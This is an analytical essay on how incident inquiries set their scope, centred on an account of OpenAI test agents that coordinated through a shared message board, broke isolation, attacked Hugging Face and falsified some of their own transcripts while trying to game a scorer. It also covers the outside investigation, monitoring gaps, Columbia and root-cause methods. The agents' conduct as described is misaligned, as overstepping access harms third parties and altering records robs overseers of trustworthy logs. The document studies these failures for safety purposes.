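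Insiders can act sooner than outside investigators. Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the Tempe crash. When it resumed nine months later, it had put a second person back in each car, added live monitoring of the operator's attention, and changed how the software braked and predicted pedestrians' paths. The NTSB published its report eleven months after testing resumed. This comparison slightly overstates the insiders' advantage, because the NTSB's investigators had been telling Uber about safety problems as they found them.

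Outside investigators also rely on insiders to understand the system. Exponent used Cruise's own software to view the car's data. The NTSB discussed with Uber whether the company's changes would have prevented the crash, and Uber ran the simulation. In it, the revised software detected Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The result is plausible and useful, but it came from the company with the most to gain from it. To check it, an investigator would have needed access to the software and someone able to run it.

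The NTSB handles this dependence by making companies parties to an investigation without giving them the final say. Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department all took part in the Tempe inquiry, and the NTSB criticised two of them. For AI incidents, companies can arrange something similar by contract, as Anthropic and OpenAI have each done with METR. The company then negotiates dates, access and publication rules with the people who will investigate it.

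## The inquiry into OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's arrangement with METR has already produced a public report, so outsiders can see how negotiated terms affected an AI inquiry. The incident began in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an AI agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 of them began exchanging messages through a shared internal service, and some reached the internet. Many had tasks with no valid solution, and they searched together for another way to get a passing score. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets,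 and gained control of parts of its production systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gave an outside account of what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research.

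### What the terms left out

OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July. It said it chose the start date because an agent gained administrator rights over the shared service that day, and the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. These limits are reasonable for a history of the attack, but they excluded the improvised message boards that agents had been using during training since May, and the agents' further break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

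Fortune (2026) gave the inquiry's dates as 7 to 13 July. Those are not the dates in its terms, but they nearly match the evidence, because virtually all the transcripts the investigators read came from 7 July or later. On 6 July OpenAI had switched to a fresh copy of the shared service, which it said erased the agents' earlier messages. However, OpenAI also wrote in its technical report that it had preserved the old service's storage, so a copy of those messages may survive. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch, which they had requested.

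They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what the agents did, how the agents reasoned about it, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. The first six resemble questions METR had proposed in July for inquiries of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement left out three others from METR's proposal: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies.

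OpenAI's additional question was fair, and the answer was yes. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw, which gave many agents a reason to look for another way. Still, the question directed attention to a test that other people had built. The terms left out the question about training, which would have directed attention to OpenAI.

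Because training was out of scope, the investigators stopped while they still had a lead. A researcher told them that the agents had sometimes had to collaborate with other agents during training, which could explain why they followed requests from the message board. Wijk and colleagues recorded the suggestion and noted that it was out of scope. OpenAI did look into it, and concluded that the agents' habit of improvising ways to communicate came from training with an official collaboration tool and had spread to situations where the tool was switched off. This is plausible, but the outside investigators could not check it.

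The end date also weakened the evidence from before it. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it and could have edited or deleted messages. Wijk and colleagues thought this unlikely because they had seen agents try and fail to delete messages, and because the agents had little reason to tamper with them. But Wijk and colleagues had no transcripts from after 13 July, so they could not rule it out.

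### Redactions, credits and future access

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version had over 100 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model behind most of the attack. Wijk and colleagues state at the top that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their notes help readers see where most of the important gaps are, though not what was removed.

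OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, and the investigators made changes in response. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they value at about $400,000.

Wijk and colleagues also disclose that they knew a report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions. Unlike the consultant in the database case, they risked losing access, for themselves and other investigators, rather than a fee. Readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

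### How more transcripts changed the findings

OpenAI planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice. They worked on its premises for six days in all and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth.

| Visit | Evidence | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts at first, then about 285; the full message board arrived late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
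| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with time to decode files and trace messages | A better grasp of the agents' reasoning, but great uncertainty about how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | A further set of 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the first; about 1,300 in total | The history of the agents' joint projects, and the discovery that some agents had altered their own transcripts |

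OpenAI had assembled the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face or of the weaknesses the agents had used. This was a natural way to reconstruct a break-in, and also a clear case of "what you look for is what you find", because a search for known steps in an attack tends to miss agents that contributed in ways nobody has recognised yet.

To measure how much they were missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators traced only three of these to agents in the 285 transcripts. A more detailed search by OpenAI traced six. OpenAI then repeated the test with around 300 messages about the attack, traced a quarter of them, and estimated the true share at roughly 30%.

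For the last visit, OpenAI selected transcripts by running a simple search for contact with the main message board. The investigators drew another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and six more to a particular agent. They concluded that they now had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, although some transcripts were incomplete.

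The extra evidence corrected mistakes as well as filling gaps. Wijk and colleagues had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the last visit they learned that it was usually the name of an agent that had handed out about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. They also found that at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained false records of what an agent had done. The alterations they found were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. An earlier search for deception in the smaller set had not found any of this.

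The inquiry could easily have ended before either discovery. On 3 August, the investigators asked for broader data but offered to continue without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose to have them continue without it because assembling the data would have taken much longer. If the investigators had published after the second visit, they would have disclosed that their evidence was incomplete, but readers would not have learned that some of the transcripts were false.

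### What even the larger set could not show

Tens of thousands of agents ran, but the investigators studied only the transcripts of those that had found the board. They could describe what these agents did but could not compare them with agents that had kept to their tasks.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) uses the company's wider records to make part of that comparison. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. This is strong evidence that hopeless tasks contributed to the incident, but it doesn't separate the hopelessness from its effects. Agents also used the board more when they reasoned more, and an agent that never finds a solution may simply have more time to look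 around.

The investigators could not rerun events, either. About 95% of the agents in the attack used the unreleased research model, which OpenAI had deactivated, encrypted and closed even to its own researchers. This was a sensible precaution after an attack, but it meant the team could not restore an agent to the moment before it joined and test whether, for instance, a clear way to report an impossible task would have stopped it. Anthropic had done reruns of this kind with Mythos 5.

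At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they say they don't know, and they did not check how those transcripts ended. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. Without knowing what stopped the first group, readers can't judge how much further the attack would have gone.

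### An involved model as investigator

There were more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and three people could not read them all in six days. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's publicly available model. These agents often managed other agents, and together they wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The humans read selected passages and checked what they could.

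GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack and accounted for about 5% of the agents. The investigators list three problems with relying on GPT-5.6 Sol.

One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators did not notice some of the agents' errors for a while and expect that others remain. A search for altered transcripts missed a case involving the agent that founded the message board.

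The model also tended to take on the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. One attacking agent had submitted harmful code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent that wrote this up did not make clear that the submission was deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewed the episode and suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because the attacking agent had obtained approval from the message board. The reviewer had adopted the attackers' idea of who could give permission. In Rasmussen's terms, it shared their sense of what was normal, a serious defect in an investigator, who has to decide which acts need explaining.

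Finally, the model might have lied. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but they are not confident they would have. They also worried that reading so many messages about cooperation between agents could make the analysis agents more inclined to protect those agents.

These problems affect the investigators' finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans more than they affect the tracing of messages. The investigators could check the tracing against the board itself, and OpenAI repeated the first version of that test. The deception finding depends on GPT-5.6 Sol recognising deception, and the harmful code example shows that the model could read a deceptive act and understate its seriousness.

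When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own computers. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the resulting reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions over five days. Filters also hindered Wijk and colleagues until OpenAI switched the filters off. OpenAI also raised their text-processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (pieces of words) a minute. OpenAI, which commissioned the investigation, therefore controlled the investigators' tools as well as their evidence.

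An independent model could have partly checked GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the transcripts. OpenAI could have run a downloadable model on its own computers, so that no transcript left the company, and the investigators could have compared the two models' readings of a sample. They could then have started their own reading with the transcripts on which the models disagreed. Agreement would not have proved both models right, because models can share faults.

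### Three accounts of the cause

Hugging Face was the first to name a cause. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared four days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents, and it identifies two weaknesses in how Hugging Face processed datasets as "the root vulnerability". Hugging Face had already fixed both when the disclosure appeared.

| Account | Causes named | Remedies | Left unexamined |
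|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | Weaknesses in its processing of datasets | Closed the weaknesses, replaced credentials, sped up alerts | Who had attacked, and why |
| OpenAI, 26 August | Cheating, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, goals taken from other agents; missing safeguards; weak escalation of warnings | Stronger isolation, more monitoring, new training, a clearer incident process | Why the early warnings did not lead to action |
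| Wijk and colleagues, 26 August | Impossible tasks, a shared service, many long-running agents, a mistaken belief about scoring | None, because remedies were out of scope | Training, safeguards and OpenAI's response |

Hugging Face stopped its investigation at a preventable cause, which was reasonable at the time because it could not retrain an unknown attacker's model, and other attackers could have used the same weaknesses. But somebody who read only its disclosure would attribute the incident to a flaw in one company's software.

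OpenAI traced the behaviour much further back, to training, which fits poorly with the earlier prediction that AI developers will attribute failures to configuration. In its retrospective review, it found that agents probed their surroundings in forbidden ways more often as one training run went on, and that serious unauthorised communication increased. That run contributed to the research model. Some agents had earned rewards for such behaviour, which would have strengthened it. OpenAI says in its summary only that this "may have contributed" to the attack. That is a fair reading of the two trends, because nobody has tested their effect by training a model differently.

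OpenAI's technical report also calls the incident an outlier that needed a rare combination of events. The attack on another company may have been rare, but OpenAI's own chronology shows that much of the behaviour behind it was not. Agents left notes for one another in mid-May, reached the internet by 26 May, and gained administrator rights on 26 June. On 19 July, agents using a different unreleased model found material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain those rights. The terms of the outside inquiry left out some questions, including whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern.

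### Why the agents attacked

The two accounts published on 26 August differ on why the agents acted as they did. OpenAI calls looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident. Wijk and colleagues think the agents acted mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and only secondarily to get answers.

The investigators' evidence comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. GPT-5.6 Sol found signs that 97 of them were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, so at least 86 showed signs of both. When it had to choose a main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

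OpenAI gives some support to their view. It acknowledges that most of the agents had already worked out the correct flag from public information but kept going because they thought it would not be enough. They had read that the scorer would also check how an agent obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so they could have passed immediately by submitting the flag.

This mistaken belief passes the counterfactual test about as well as any other factor. Without it, many agents would probably have submitted their flags and finished days before the attack. Yet neither OpenAI nor the investigators present it as the root cause, because the obvious remedy would be to tell agents that the scorer is easy to cheat, which no developer wants to do. They focus instead on causes with acceptable remedies, such as the impossible tasks or the agents' failure to give up.

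The disagreement about the agents' motive could still affect what OpenAI does. If the agents were mostly trying to get answers, keeping answers out of reach would remove much of their reason to attack. If they were mostly trying to satisfy a scorer, they might attack anything that seemed likely to hold information about it, and OpenAI would need to change how they respond to a task they can't complete. OpenAI plans to reward agents for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely, which would help in either case.

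### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI staff had several chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the shared service to communicate. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After the service failed on 4 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders repaired the service, and OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July.

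OpenAI explains that the leaders who handled the July failure did not know about the message board or understand its significance. It admits that some early signals should have led to a faster response. But it does not explain how an observation made in May did not reach those leaders, and it gives the advice of 27 June without the reasons for it. It says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, so its search for causes may continue.

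*OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security consultancy IANS, emphasises missed warnings and gaps in monitoring and governance. Wijk and colleagues had to leave these out, so although their report is the best source on why the agents attacked, readers have to rely on OpenAI to learn why nobody stopped them.

OpenAI's main answer to the second question is that it had not applied its monitoring software, which read models' chains of thought for signs of trouble, to these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate has two weaknesses. It is for the system in use in late August, which staff had improved with the benefit of hindsight. Also, an alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and on 27 June responders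 received an alert but let the run continue. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule addresses the second weakness more directly than better monitoring does.

OpenAI makes a similar claim about safeguards. In tests after the incident, adding the instructions and surrounding software from its public products could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. OpenAI does not name the model in its summary. It had also deliberately left some safeguards off in the original test to measure what its models could do without them. It can extend monitoring to such tests without defeating that purpose, but it can't restore every filter.

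### Whether wider access answered the critics

On 24 July, before the inquiry began, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details from OpenAI, including how the model had rationalised what it did. OpenAI promised a review with outside advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee. The advisers included the security firm CrowdStrike, which OpenAI had retained to assist its outside lawyers.

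Wijk and colleagues gave a good answer to the question about the agents' reasoning. They quote agents that recognised that the attack was outside their task but carried on because the task seemed impossible and other agents were doing it. They also found a few that held back. This evidence is more informative than a Hugging Face employee's remark, quoted by Fortune (2026) in July, that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its systems, but not the reasoning that OpenAI had recorded.

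The case against the inquiry is that its scope was too restricted. Fortune pointed out in August that OpenAI had limited the period under investigation. IANS's advisers thought OpenAI's report left open what standards, controls and governance the industry should adopt. The inquiry's terms also kept the outside investigators from examining that subject. A sceptic could add that the company under investigation chose the dates, supplied the data, provided the model used for the analysis and edited the result.

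The investigators reply that OpenAI was more forthcoming than its original terms required. It invited them back twice, gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and made researchers available during a very busy period. They call the exercise an excellent precedent. The record supports their account of access, since OpenAI helped show that its first selection of transcripts was inadequate and then provided a much better one.

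OpenAI gave the investigators more evidence but did not expand the range of questions they could ask. On the third visit, they learned far more about what agents did between 7 and 13 July, but they still had no authority to ask how training had produced the behaviour or why staff had let the tests resume, and more transcripts could not make up for that. OpenAI also decided whether to grant each extension, whereas the NTSB decides for itself when it needs more evidence.

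The arrangement also prevented each side from checking the other's conclusions. OpenAI saw drafts of the investigators' report, but the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to verify it. The two reports appear to conflict on whether the logs are reliable, which matters to any later inquiry. OpenAI writes that it observed attempts to manipulate records of the agents' actions, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which such attempts had succeeded. Both statements can be true if the graders and monitors use a different log from the one OpenAI gave the investigators. If they use the same one, some of OpenAI's monitoring depends on records that its agents have learned to falsify.

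## Ways to set the boundary of an inquiry openly

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack published their terms, so readers of their report could see what OpenAI had put off limits. The Swedish investigators' stop rules, such as ending the inquiry once they had about five things to fix, became known only because researchers interviewed the investigators. An investigator can make a stop rule explicit by writing it down before the analysis starts.

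### A written stop rule

*Root Cause Analysis* (Ladkin, 2012) defines a stopping rule as a "reasoned and explicit" means of deciding when a necessary causal factor counts as a root cause. A root cause is then a necessary factor with no earlier cause once the analyst has applied the rule, so the rule must be chosen before a root cause can be named. Ladkin drafted these definitions for an international standard but later expected that it would not use them. The existing official engineering vocabulary defined root cause analysis as a search for the cause of a failure "so it can be removed". Ladkin objected that some investigations are mainly meant to assign responsibility. That definition also gives analysts a reason to ignore causes that have no known remedy.

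Why-Because Analysis, the method Ladkin has developed, puts the stop rule at the beginning:

1. Choose a stop rule and use it to collect the facts that seem relevant.
2. Choose the event to explain.
3. Pick out its immediate causes and check each one with a counterfactual test.
4. Do the same for each of those causes, drawing an arrow from every cause to its effect.
5. Check whether the causes of each event are complete, and add facts where they aren't. If a fact is unavailable, add an assumption and label it as one.
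6. Finish when every event has enough causes, except where the rule ends the search.

The two tests are mirror images. For an event B with causes A₁ to Aₙ:

- Counterfactual test: if A₁ had not occurred, B would not have occurred. The analyst repeats this for each cause, imagining a world that is otherwise as similar as possible to the real one.
- Completeness test: if B had not occurred, at least one of A₁ to Aₙ would not have occurred.

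The counterfactual test removes facts that made no difference. The completeness test reveals that something is missing.

Suppose the investigator of the database case decides to stop at decisions made by the firm, the vendor or the cloud provider. The event to explain is the permanent loss of the data, and its immediate causes are the deletion and the useless backups. Each passes the counterfactual test, and together they pass the completeness test, because the firm could have kept its data only if one of them had been absent. The investigator then explains the deletion by the agent's command and its administrator's permissions. Both were necessary, but together they fail the completeness test, because the provider could have held the deletion for a day and let the developer cancel it. The investigator has to add that the provider deleted the data without a delay, which was not among the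 original eight factors.

The completeness test therefore makes the investigator look for missing causes alongside those already listed, but it doesn't determine how far back to go. If the rule were to stop at the firm's own decisions, the graph would omit the vendor's training and could still pass both tests. Ladkin acknowledges that the completeness test is the only constraint on the choice of rule, and claims only that an analysis is objective relative to that rule. A reader who finds the rule too narrow can still extend the graph from where it stopped.

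Other methods have no explicit stop rule. In SOL, a German method used mainly in nuclear power, the analyst stops after answering a checklist of questions. In Multilinear Events Sequencing, the analyst stops when the information seems sufficient.

Ladkin reports that a beginner using the supporting software can typically produce a passable analysis with the method within two hours, although beginners find it hard to extract the right facts from a narrative. The method's graph of a commercial aviation accident typically has 30 to 120 boxes, compared with 20 to 40 in an AcciMap. The case for the method rests on its logic and its use in rail and aviation, which is weaker evidence than a trial in which separate teams applied the same rule. Its strict test can also exclude factors, such as the missing law, that may only have made the deletion more likely.

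### A method that covers every level of control

Why-Because Analysis allows an investigator to write a stop rule that ends the inquiry at the operator. Leveson's CAST, the procedure for applying her STAMP model to an accident, makes that harder. The investigator draws the control structure, which shows everyone responsible for keeping the system safe. The investigator then works up from the physical process and asks at each level what people were responsible for, what they did, what they knew, and why their decisions seemed right at the time.

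In the database case, the investigator could not stop at the engineer who granted the permissions, because the diagram would also show the manager, the vendor and the legislature. If nobody had examined the vendor, the diagram would make that omission easy to see.

CAST changes where investigators apply a stop rule, but they still need one. They have to decide who belongs on the diagram. The buyers who preferred agents that work without interruption had no formal duty to control anything, so an investigator could easily leave them out. Investigators also have to decide how much explanation is enough at each level. An investigator who learns that the manager faced a product launch could stop asking about the deadline, or could go on to ask who set the launch date.

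The evidence for CAST is mixed. Applying STAMP to the Grayrigg case revealed missing feedback but took longer than the other methods. In the 2023 reliability experiment, CAST users still often disagreed. The researchers supplied the control structure, so the experiment did not test whether users would draw the structure's boundary in the same place.

### Several models or a mixed team

An organisation can also have two teams analyse the same accident with different models, to reveal causes that one model would miss. Different methods produced largely different causes for the Sewol ferry disaster, which suggests that a second model could add many. But some of the extra findings would be noise, since people disagree even with their own earlier analyses, so the teams would need to check each additional cause with something like Ladkin's counterfactual test. They should work separately before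 they compare results, and publish the disagreements that remain. The organisation would have to pay for the analysis twice.

A mixed team can bring in different assumptions with fewer resources. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board became one as it added members. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts, and NASA, the US space agency, activated the outside board within hours. *The Investigation* (2003), an appendix to the board's final report, lists the members. Most of the original members held government posts, many of them in military or aviation safety. The board then added a retired industrial executive, an aeronautics professor, a physicist with a Nobel Prize, a former astronaut and a professor of space policy.

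The board's members worked in four groups, which covered management and maintenance, training and operations, engineering, and NASA's history, budget and culture. The board set up the groups in its first week, but two of the three people in the last group didn't join until March. It therefore seems to have chosen the question before it had all the expertise to answer it. Members could also publish minority reports. We can't tell from one board how much a less varied team would have missed.

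### How the Columbia board widened its own scope

NASA had written the board's original charter as part of an emergency plan. In the first week, the members proposed rewriting it because they thought that some provisions would hinder them and that the charter didn't ensure their independence from NASA. Graham Warwick wrote in FlightGlobal at the time that an early clarification of the charter was meant to avoid the criticism that followed NASA's investigation of the 1986 Challenger disaster.

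Sean O'Keefe, NASA's administrator, signed the new charter on 18 February, after three drafts. It gave the board its own staff, budget and records, and let its chairman, the retired admiral Harold Gehman, appoint more members. The board would release its report to Congress, the White House, NASA, the public and the astronauts' families at the same time. O'Keefe also waived NASA's standard investigation procedures and authorised the board to pursue "whatever avenue you deem appropriate".

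The board explained why it went beyond the technical cause in its executive summary, which Spaceflight Now published. It had recognised early on that the accident was probably not random and likely had roots in NASA's history and culture. According to the appendix, committees in Congress had also asked for a broad review of the shuttle programme since its beginning, and the board expanded its scope significantly in response. The two explanations are compatible, but the second suggests that investigators can widen an inquiry more easily when a powerful body wants them to.

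The Columbia Accident Investigation Board named a physical cause, insulating foam that struck the shuttle after lift-off and breached its heat protection. It also named an organisational cause, which Warwick reported Gehman as describing as the loss of NASA's "system of checks and balances". In its main report (2003), the board traced the accident partly to the end of the Cold War, which had removed the most important political support for human space flight.

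The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that it had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation at NASA, but instead found a safety culture "straining to hold together the vestiges" of a once robust programme. This mistaken expectation is useful evidence against the strong claim that a model determines the findings, even though the board wrote about it afterwards. A sceptic could still see the investigation as another case of "what you look for is what you find", because the board suspected NASA's culture early and became more convinced as it went on.

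To cover this much, the board worked for about seven months with more than a hundred staff, and sent NASA over 600 requests for information or action. It promised witnesses confidentiality so that they would speak frankly about their organisations, which means readers can't check some of its evidence. It also depended on NASA's cooperation, since O'Keefe had to approve the charter and NASA supplied the budget.

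The booking firm in the database case could get some of the same benefit far more cheaply by letting its consultant add a question whenever the evidence pointed outside the original terms, and promising written reasons if it refused. At OpenAI, the outside investigators could have used such a clause when a researcher told them that training might have taught the agents to collaborate. OpenAI could still have refused, but readers would have seen that it had.

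### Questions and access agreed before an incident

Agreeing on an inquiry's questions before an incident makes them harder to tailor, because afterwards the company already has some idea which questions will embarrass it. On 28 July 2026, the day before outsiders began their first visit to OpenAI, METR published a list of questions for inquiries into AI agents that violate human intentions.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes two groups of questions, one about the agents' behaviour and one about its origins. The first group resembles most of the questions in OpenAI's terms. In the second, investigators would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it had emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably address its causes.

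METR wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them in depth. They would need to be able to:

- run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- read complete transcripts, or use the original test environments to reconstruct what happened
- interview staff
- search the training data with AI classifiers to see how often similar behaviour occurred

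For a deeper inquiry, METR also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the resulting model behaves. This could show whether that data made a difference, which a transcript can't show, but training another model would be expensive. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

The inquiry at OpenAI fell well short of this because the investigators could not run the research model or study its training. OpenAI didn't adopt all of METR's list, but the list was still useful because outsiders could compare it with the final terms and see which questions were missing.

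A fixed list of questions can also miss things. In The Decoder's summary, METR's questions are mostly about the model and its training. An investigator could answer them all without finding out why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue after a security alert. Interviews might reveal the reason, but only if the interviewer asked about it. Adding questions about deadlines, approvals and ignored warnings would help.

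Investigators also need records they can trust. In October, METR urged developers to treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security, because AI systems had begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. The altered transcripts at OpenAI show why developers need to do this before an incident.

Some companies have begun to agree in advance what outside evaluators can access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that, in October 2026, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models remain off limits. Anthropic gives other evaluators less access,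 and those in its lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish.

OpenAI announced four outside assessors in November, each on different terms. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. Another assessor, Apollo Research, will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can speak to and can withhold information for reasons such as security. Mother Jones isn't neutral, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but these details come from the announcements.

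Companies negotiated all of these terms and could offer narrower ones next time. A law could set fixed terms. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI proposed a federal investigator with the power to compel documents and testimony. It would open an investigation only after clear triggers and keep it "bound to the incident". That limit would protect companies from open-ended searches, but it could also prevent the investigator from widening an inquiry in the way the Columbia board thought necessary. The effect would depend largely on whether "the incident" included the training that came before it.

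### A published statement of scope, redactions and gaps

Investigators can publish the terms of an inquiry, whatever they are. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) states its terms at the top. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR adds that it describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

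When a report states the gaps in its evidence, readers can judge how much of its argument they are unable to check. Stating them can also lead to better evidence, as it did when Wijk and colleagues told OpenAI that their transcripts were incomplete, although OpenAI could have ignored them.

A good statement would also give the reason for each stop, because the reason determines what would be needed to go further. For the database case, a consultant might write:

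| Question | Where the inquiry stopped | Reason | What would take it further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the agent guess when it could have asked? | At the guess | The vendor did not share its training records | Access to the vendor's records |
| Why could the agent delete live data? | At its permissions | The firm could fix them at once | More time to trace who approved them, and why |
| Why did the firm rush the agent into service? | Not examined | The terms began on the day of the deletion | Wider terms from the firm's board |
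| Why did no rule require confirmation? | Not examined | The consultant knew little about regulation | A specialist in regulation |

Such a table would take perhaps an hour to write, and readers would be less likely to mistake the permissions for the whole explanation. However, the consultant can list only the questions somebody thought of. If nobody had asked whether the backups worked, both the table and the analysis would omit them. Disclosing a gap is also a poor substitute for getting the access needed to fill it. A company could agree to a full list of gaps because it expects most people to read only the conclusions.

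### Whether wider inquiries lead to less action

Some managers will object, with some reason, that wider inquiries produce long lists of causes and little action. No organisation can work at once on the dozens of causes named in the longest Scandinavian railway reports, and an organisation may "consider" a recommendation and then do nothing more about it.

An inquiry can search widely and still rank its recommendations or keep them few. The Columbia board made 29 recommendations about both the physical and the organisational causes. It required NASA to carry out 15 of them before the shuttle could fly again and left the others for the longer term, which gave NASA an order of priority and a strong reason to start. The NTSB examined the Tempe crash at every level from the operator to the federal regulator, yet made only six recommendations.

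Ladkin's terms offer another way to shorten the list. He uses "contributory factor" only for a necessary cause that the analyst ranks as secondary under an explicit order of priority, so the analyst has to explain the ranking. He also notes that aviation investigators must report hazards they discover even if these had nothing to do with the accident. Keeping such hazards separate from the causes lets investigators warn people about them without lengthening the causal explanation.

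A harder part of the objection is that organisations may ignore broad findings, however well investigators rank them. The Columbia board concluded that NASA had never fixed the institutional failures behind the Challenger disaster 17 years earlier, according to Spaceflight Now. Naming an organisational cause therefore doesn't ensure that anyone removes it. But this isn't a reason to prefer a narrower inquiry, since the failures would also have remained if nobody had named them. Broad recommendations can also do harm. Gehman told reporters in April 2003 that the board would approach NASA's management of risk with great care because of the "law of unintended consequences", Spaceflight Now reported. An organisation that restructures its whole safety department can end up worse off, whereas narrowing an agent's permissions is easy to test and reverse.

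### A fast, narrow inquiry followed by a deeper one

The need for quick action is a good reason to investigate in two stages. The booking firm has to know today whether the agent can still delete data, but it can wait a month to learn why the rollout was rushed. METR also suggested that narrower first inquiries could give the public basic facts while a full investigation continued. A short inquiry takes little work, and its findings can help the second team choose its questions.

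The first team may save too little evidence for the second, so it should preserve much more than it plans to read, including old model versions and records of decisions made before the incident.

The first account may also be incomplete without anyone noticing. Anthropic's July review of its cybersecurity tests missed a set of sessions that staff identified only in August and that contained a fourth incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. If the company had closed the matter in July, it would have reported only three incidents.

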